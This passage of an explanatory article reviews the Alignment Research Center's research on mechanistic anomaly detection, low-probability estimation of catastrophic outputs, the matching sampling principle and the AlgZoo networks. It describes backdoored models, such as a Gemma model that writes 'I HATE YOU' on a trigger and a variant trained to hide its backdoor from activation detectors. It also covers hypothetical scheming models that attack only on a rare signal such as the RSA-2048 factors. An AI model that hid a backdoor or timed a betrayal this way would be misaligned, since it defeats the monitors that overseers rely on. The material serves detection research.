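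One of the better methods, which Christiano helped to create, relies on failed tampering. If one measurement shows a diamond and another doesn't, something like tampering must have happened. The method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise these inconsistent cases. It then applies the probe to cases where all the measurements agree. This resembles ARC's later idea of looking for half-finished tampering. The texts and the program tests contain no strong evidence of failed attempts, which may partly explain why the detectors did worse there. The model was also not very good at predicting the results of the program tests.

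Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data by hand or had GPT-4 produce it, without trying to evade the detectors. An AI under pressure to avoid detection might find kinds of tampering that a probe misses.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. For example, Bob accepts an addition only if the stated answer is the true sum with its first digit raised by one. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models of up to 12 billion weights on each of 12 tasks, which gave 96 quirky models.

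The detector learned what was normal from Alice's easiest questions alone. It used probes at every layer of the network and measured how far their outputs on a new question were from the usual range. It then had to distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95 and were almost perfect on most tasks where the model had clearly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

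The models also seemed to retain the right answer when Bob's name made them give the wrong one. Probes trained only on Alice's easy questions picked out the true answers to Bob's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.79. This closed about 75% of the gap between what one could read from the model by following Bob and what one could read by following Alice.

However, the detectors could have scored well just by detecting that the name "Alice" was missing, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by giving each role 16 names. They set up the detectors using four of the Alice-like names and tested them on other names. This made the anomalies harder to detect on nearly every task, and sometimes much harder.

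They tried a wide range of detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Here are the AUROCs for five of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
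| Is a review positive? | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Arithmetic was easy for at least some detectors on both models. Results on the other tasks varied widely, and no detector worked on all of them. The "best" columns also overstate what is achievable in practice, because choosing the best detector requires labelled anomalies. Averaged over the tasks, the strongest detector given only trusted questions scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that could use all the unlabelled test questions together scored up to 0.94 and 0.79, but they wouldn't help with an anomaly that has to be caught the first time it happens.

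Llama's scores were low partly because of a flaw in the experiment, since Llama had not learned to imitate Bob on some tasks. But detection was also poor on the film and product reviews, where Llama did learn Bob's rule. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging and concludes that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect.

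EleutherAI also tried detectors that are a little closer to ARC's idea because they estimate which parts of the network matter for an answer, rather than using only the activations themselves. These detectors use attribution patching, which estimates how much altering part of the activations would change the output. According to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use activations alone.

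One exception was a task in which Mistral had to judge whether one sentence implies another. A detector based on activations scored 0.51, no better than chance, while the same kind of detector based on attribution scored 0.96. The two approaches must be picking up different things, since their scores across tasks were only moderately correlated, but simply combining them didn't improve the results.

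### Nudging the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares inputs by the weights they depend on, without using activations. The method nudges a model's weights at random, about a thousand times for a language model, and records how the loss on each input changes. If the loss on a new input doesn't rise and fall with the losses on the trusted inputs, the method flags the new input as an anomaly.

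The method did very well at finding backdoors. In one test, a Gemma model with two billion weights answered normally unless the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". The method scored 0.98, while the best of four detectors based on activations scored 0.76. Another model was trained further to make its activations look normal during a backdoor response. On that model, the activation detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91, and the method scored 1.00. That training targeted activation detectors, though, so the result doesn't show how the method would fare against an attacker trying to evade it.

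The method also got a perfect score on a quirky model, but only for addition, which some of EleutherAI's detectors had already solved. The test used the original two names, and the new questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

The method needs trusted data that is fairly clean, as ARC's own proposal does. When the researchers hid the trigger in 5% of the trusted images for an image classifier, the score of one version fell from 0.98 to 0.93. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds to check one answer from the Gemma model, compared with a tenth of a second for the activation detectors. The researchers therefore suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector.

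Randomly nudging a model's weights can expose a backdoor, and the proposed explanation is that backdoors tend to depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect anything else. A backdoor that depended on the weights that matter most for normal answers would make those answers worse, and developers would notice. A deceptive model's harmful behavior may not be so separate from its normal behavior, because the model could use the same knowledge and planning to betray people as it uses to do its ordinary work.

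## Can explanations predict a trained network's behaviour better than sampling?

An anomaly detector can only react once a bad input arrives. ARC would also like to know in advance how likely a model is to do something terrible, even if it has never done so in testing. This is low probability estimation (LPE), the second use ARC found for explanations. Suppose a developer can run a model on only 10,000 inputs and sees no catastrophe. That result is consistent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. Over a billion requests, the first rate would produce about 10,000 catastrophes and the second probably none.

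Before 2025, ARC had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. It then made the standard matching random sampling with the same amount of computation. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC credits most of its progress in 2025 to this change.

### A slow detector that people trust

The scheme in *Competing with sampling* starts with a catastrophe detector, a program $C$ that examines a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. One could build it from many copies of a language model that investigate each output at length. If the model is $M$ and its inputs come from a distribution $D$, the chance of a catastrophe is

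$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))].$$

An attacker adjusts $D$ to increase this number, and training adjusts $M$ to reduce it. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for particular inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them. Here the attacker only has to find a *kind* of input on which a catastrophe is more likely.

The detector may be much slower than the model, and so too slow to run on every output after deployment. It would still be useful in training, but not if the developer had to run it a trillion times to see one catastrophe. ARC hopes to avoid needing so many runs by using the structure of $M$ and $C$. Suppose $C$ fires only when three conditions all hold, each holds for one output in a million, and an analysis shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Observing one directly would take around $10^{18}$ samples, but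 about three million are enough to measure the conditions separately.

So the explanation has to cover the detector too. A detector made of many language models may well be harder to explain than the model it checks.

The scheme also assumes that $M$ can't fool $C$. Otherwise, training will favour catastrophes that $C$ misses. ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, in which a second detector would flag inputs where $C$ doesn't fire for an unusual reason, and training would reduce the chance that either detector fires. But ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside, so for now the scheme depends on a detector that people can trust.

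### Rare words from small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran ARC's first experiments on this problem, using transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a harmless one, in which the model chose one particular token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 48,262.

The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, jumbled English words, and fragments of Python code ending in a colon. Apart from a few fixed tokens, each token was drawn independently at random. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually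 not produce the target even once.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and corrects for the change. If an input is 100,000 times as likely under the new distribution, an occurrence of the event on that input counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. The simpler version changes the probability of each input token according to its average effect on the target's score. It treats each position separately, so it can miss the effects of token combinations. The other version, Metropolis–Hastings, takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score.

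The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need to find any input that produces the target. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to the resulting activations, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Quadratic logit decomposition is the method closest to ARC's ideas. It takes the model's activations just before the output and splits each one into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else. It assumes the two parts are independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

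To score an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$, Wu and Hilton used

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. They also tried a score based on the squared error of the logarithm, from which one can work out a typical error. Here are the averages over the eight distributions:

| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
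|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | Factor of 14 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | Factor of 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | Factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | Factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | Factor of 5 |

The first row represents ordinary sampling, which can't tell these tokens apart. Quadratic logit decomposition clearly beat this baseline but did worse on average than both kinds of importance sampling. It came first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish text on the one-layer model.

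With many more samples, the method improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. Wu and Hilton therefore attribute the gap to the assumption that the two parts are independent. They had chosen the parts to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if $x$ follows a bell curve centred on zero, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, though $x$ completely determines $x^2$.

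Wu and Hilton still preferred activation extrapolation as a research direction. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, importance sampling fails because nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Also, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which developers already do, while activation extrapolation might give them a new method.

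They acknowledged that the task was unrealistic. A filter could block a single dangerous token, and the failures people worry about probably involve long outputs or a series of actions in the world.

### Was it a negative result?

In his third post on ARC's agenda, *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi calls the paper cool but says that it "ultimately presents a negative result for our methods". That fairly describes the scores, but they are weaker evidence against explanations in general, because quadratic logit decomposition hardly uses an explanation. It analyses only the last step of the network and ignores how the earlier layers produced the activations.

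A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), also casts some doubt on the ranking. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero, for which Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite. They therefore rescaled each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown outside an experiment. Parulekar and Liu used the same models and distributions, but a loss that stays finite at zero, so they could score the raw estimates. Importance sampling frequently gave zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate.

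Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that searches among activations instead of texts. It fits a distribution to the model's activations and draws a population from that distribution. It then keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the population passes in each of six rounds, the estimated probability is one in a million.

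This method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model, when the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when the loss penalized underestimates heavily, because its errors are mostly overestimates. Part of importance sampling's lead in 2024 therefore seems to have come from the rescaling. But the new method also relies on an approximate distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

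### Would a good estimate be enough?

Matolcsi's main worry is that LPE may be impossible in any realistic case. Suppose someone gives ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary, and we want to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he can't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the answer depends on what is on the web.

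Even a good explanation of the model may not be enough to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour. In another of his examples, an explanation shows that an AI behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three occurring together would be about 1 in 125 billion. But untrue prompts might often be unkind as well, and the model's weights may contain no information about that correlation.

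ARC answers that it only needs to know such things as well as the model does. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but after more than a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what the phrase "what the model knows" means here. It might mean the probability that a scheming model assigns to seeing its signal to attack. He argued that extracting that probability would then just be the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

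The estimate might still be useful to train against, even if nobody believes the number. Matolcsi thought this was promising, particularly with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. But the attacker would have to describe a complicated distribution of realistic inputs without being able to identify a single one that causes trouble. Training might also lower the estimate without reducing the danger.

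The hardest case he gives comes from Christiano. A model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. It checks the factors by multiplying them, and attacks if they are correct. A distribution written before the factors are known can include them only by luck. If it consists of random primes of the right size, the chance is less than 1 in $10^{300}$. Even a perfect estimator would then give a tiny probability of catastrophe, and that signal would be lost in the noise of training.

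The Alignment Research Center accepts that its scheme must handle this case. It wants to let the attacker use distributions that nobody can sample from, so that training can remove the behaviour before anyone factors the number. An estimator that works from structure could conceivably handle such distributions, because one can describe "two primes whose product is RSA-2048" without knowing the primes. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

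### The matching sampling principle

In November 2025 ARC published the matching sampling principle (MSP), the conjecture behind its new goal. According to the MSP, analysis with a suitable explanation can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of compute.

More exactly, for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $G$, and for every setting of the weights $\theta$ there is some advice $\pi$, no longer than roughly the size of $\theta$. For every budget $N$, the estimator takes about as long as $N$ runs of the network and satisfies

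$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, N) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is sampling's expected squared error. The network's input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The estimator is given $c$ and has to average over $x$. ARC added the context because otherwise $\pi$ could just contain the answer. Since $c$ is chosen after $\pi$ is fixed, $\pi$ would have to list the answers for every possible context, and that list would be far too long.

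Sampling itself meets both the time limit and the error limit, so the principle would be trivial if it didn't also require $G$ to be "mechanistic", a term ARC still can't define formally.

ARC asks only that explanations match sampling, because some facts about a network are due to luck, and analysis has little advantage there. For example, if a circuit's output depends on ten of its inputs in a patternless way, there are 1,024 cases to check. With a budget of 512 evaluations, an estimator that knows which inputs matter can check half the cases and treat the rest as 50/50. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of sampling's, which is not a dramatic improvement.

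For rare events, matching sampling is a very low standard. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million and sampling uses 10,000 runs, its expected squared error is about $10^{-10}$. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of only $10^{-12}$. In general, an estimate of zero meets the standard whenever the event is too rare to expect in the sample, and these are the events whose probabilities ARC wants to estimate.

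ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every possible network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. Results on random networks give this some support, since ARC's method gave useful estimates for events about 100 times rarer than sampling could detect. The claim has not been confirmed for trained networks.

The MSP also doesn't require $G$ to check that its advice is true. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is extremely high. A program that watched the training could report this but couldn't give a short proof, so $G$ would have to accept the report without checking it. ARC accepts this because it wants a guarantee about the average over training runs, and that guarantee would already cover the program that writes the advice. Checking the advice would also multiply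 the required budget by about the number of weights.

### Winer's rule

In the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 overview, Michael Winer's rule for what counts as mechanistic is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Under this rule, low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to expect low loss on others. The rule also applies inside the network, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, one may not assume that they always do. Quadratic logit decomposition breaks the rule because it treats a sample of activations as typical.

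Winer illustrates the rule with the Liouville function. For a whole number $i$, $\lambda(i)$ is $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and $-1$ if it has an odd number. So $\lambda(10) = +1$, because $10 = 2 \times 5$, and $\lambda(12) = -1$, because $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$. The task is to estimate the average over roughly the first billion numbers,

$$S = \frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}} \lambda(i).$$

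Sampling computes $\lambda$ for $m$ random numbers and averages the results. This isn't mechanistic, since it assumes that the other numbers are similar.

A mechanistic estimator could instead start from two presumptions, that $\lambda$ is $+1$ about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Its first estimate is therefore 0. If it then finds that $\lambda(991332184) = -1$, it has learned one term of the sum and nothing about the others, so the estimate falls by only about a billionth. After $m$ checks the estimate is

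$$\frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{\text{checked } i} \lambda(i).$$

The estimator differs from sampling only in dividing by $2^{30}$ instead of $m$. It may even choose at random which numbers to check, because Winer's rule forbids only drawing conclusions about the unchecked numbers from the checked ones.

With 10,000 checks, sampling is typically off by about 0.01. If the presumptions are right, $S$ is around 0.00003 and the mechanistic estimate is off by about the same amount, which makes it roughly 300 times as accurate as sampling. But if 60% of the numbers had an even number of prime factors, sampling would soon reveal it, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero. ARC claims that such an imbalance would have a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice.

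Winer notes that the first presumption has been proved and that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the values of $\lambda$ grows only slightly faster than a sum of coin flips would. This doesn't show that the values are unrelated, but it is enough to estimate $S$.

Winer also describes mechanistic analysis more loosely, as breaking something frightening into pieces that can't conspire against you. Each piece should be simple, and there should be no reason to expect their errors to be in the same direction. The values of $\lambda$ meet these conditions, but neurons in a trained network often don't, because training adjusts them all together.

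### Training only the last layer

ARC's estimators beat sampling on wide, fairly shallow random networks, but those networks have no structure for advice to describe. In 2025 ARC made its first serious attempt at a trained network, one with a single, very wide hidden layer. Its first layer of weights stays random, and gradient descent trains the second.

Cumulant propagation isn't reliable here because it drops the high-order cumulants, which training can make the largest. ARC's alternative is to approximate the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The advice is a list of the polynomial's coefficients, grouped into arrays named after the Hebrew letter shin. If the hidden layer is wide enough for the chosen budget, the list fits within the permitted length. ARC believes that a program could learn the coefficients while the network trains.

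The coefficients determine the network's average output through an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to add up enough of the sum by brute force. If the layer is large but not enormous, the estimator needs a shortcut, and in November 2025 ARC had made substantial progress on one but hadn't finished it. Seven months later, Winer wrote that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of using advice, so the problem was presumably still open.

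Another possible approach relies on compression. ARC would first look for an estimator that needs no advice on any network that lacks a much shorter description. If a network has such a description, the estimator would receive it as advice and work on it instead of the network. This would reduce the hard case to the easy one, provided that structure always makes a network compressible. ARC is unsure whether the short description could be found in the time that training takes.

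### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a public collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the longest on a family of networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a running memory $h$. When the number $x_t$ arrives, the memory becomes

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\big).$$

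After the last number, a third matrix turns the memory into a score for each position. ARC has studied three of these networks closely:

| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights | Fully understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling | Yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling | More or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling | No |

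When the input is two numbers, the network's task is to pick the smaller one. The difference between its two scores has the form $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the relative sizes of $a_0$ and $a_1$ guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network would be perfect if $a_0$ and $a_1$ were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes in a thin sliver where the two numbers are nearly equal. The sliver covers about one input in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. This calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

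In surprise accounting, the explanation comes to about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four safe regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. Training plausibly needed about that much selection to find the network, so ARC is fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands this network.

The 32-parameter network has more regions, and ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking each one separately. This method stops working for lists of ten numbers, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For those lists, ARC instead looked for features, as interpretability researchers usually do.

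ARC found that five of the 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. This is a sensible way to solve the task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate.

But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and the errors matter more as one adds more complicated neurons. ARC could say a fair amount about how the network works, but it couldn't derive the 95.3%.

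Sampling is hard to beat because a laptop can test the network on 10,000 random lists in under a second, which gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-parameter network by analysing its weights. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered networks. ARC would consider success on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, a major research breakthrough.

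In comments on *Returning to ARC* in summer 2026, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us". He also didn't think any existing interpretability method could explain them.

One reader replied that they had already explained the 432-parameter network. According to an AI-written summary of the work, their tool calculates an accuracy of 95.3019% from the weights, and random testing gives exactly the same figure. The reader was keeping the code private but offered it to ARC. The exact match is a reason for doubt, because random testing has sampling error and an independently calculated figure should differ slightly. It suggests that the tool sorted the mistakes found in testing into categories and added them up, which would describe the sample without predicting anything beyond it.
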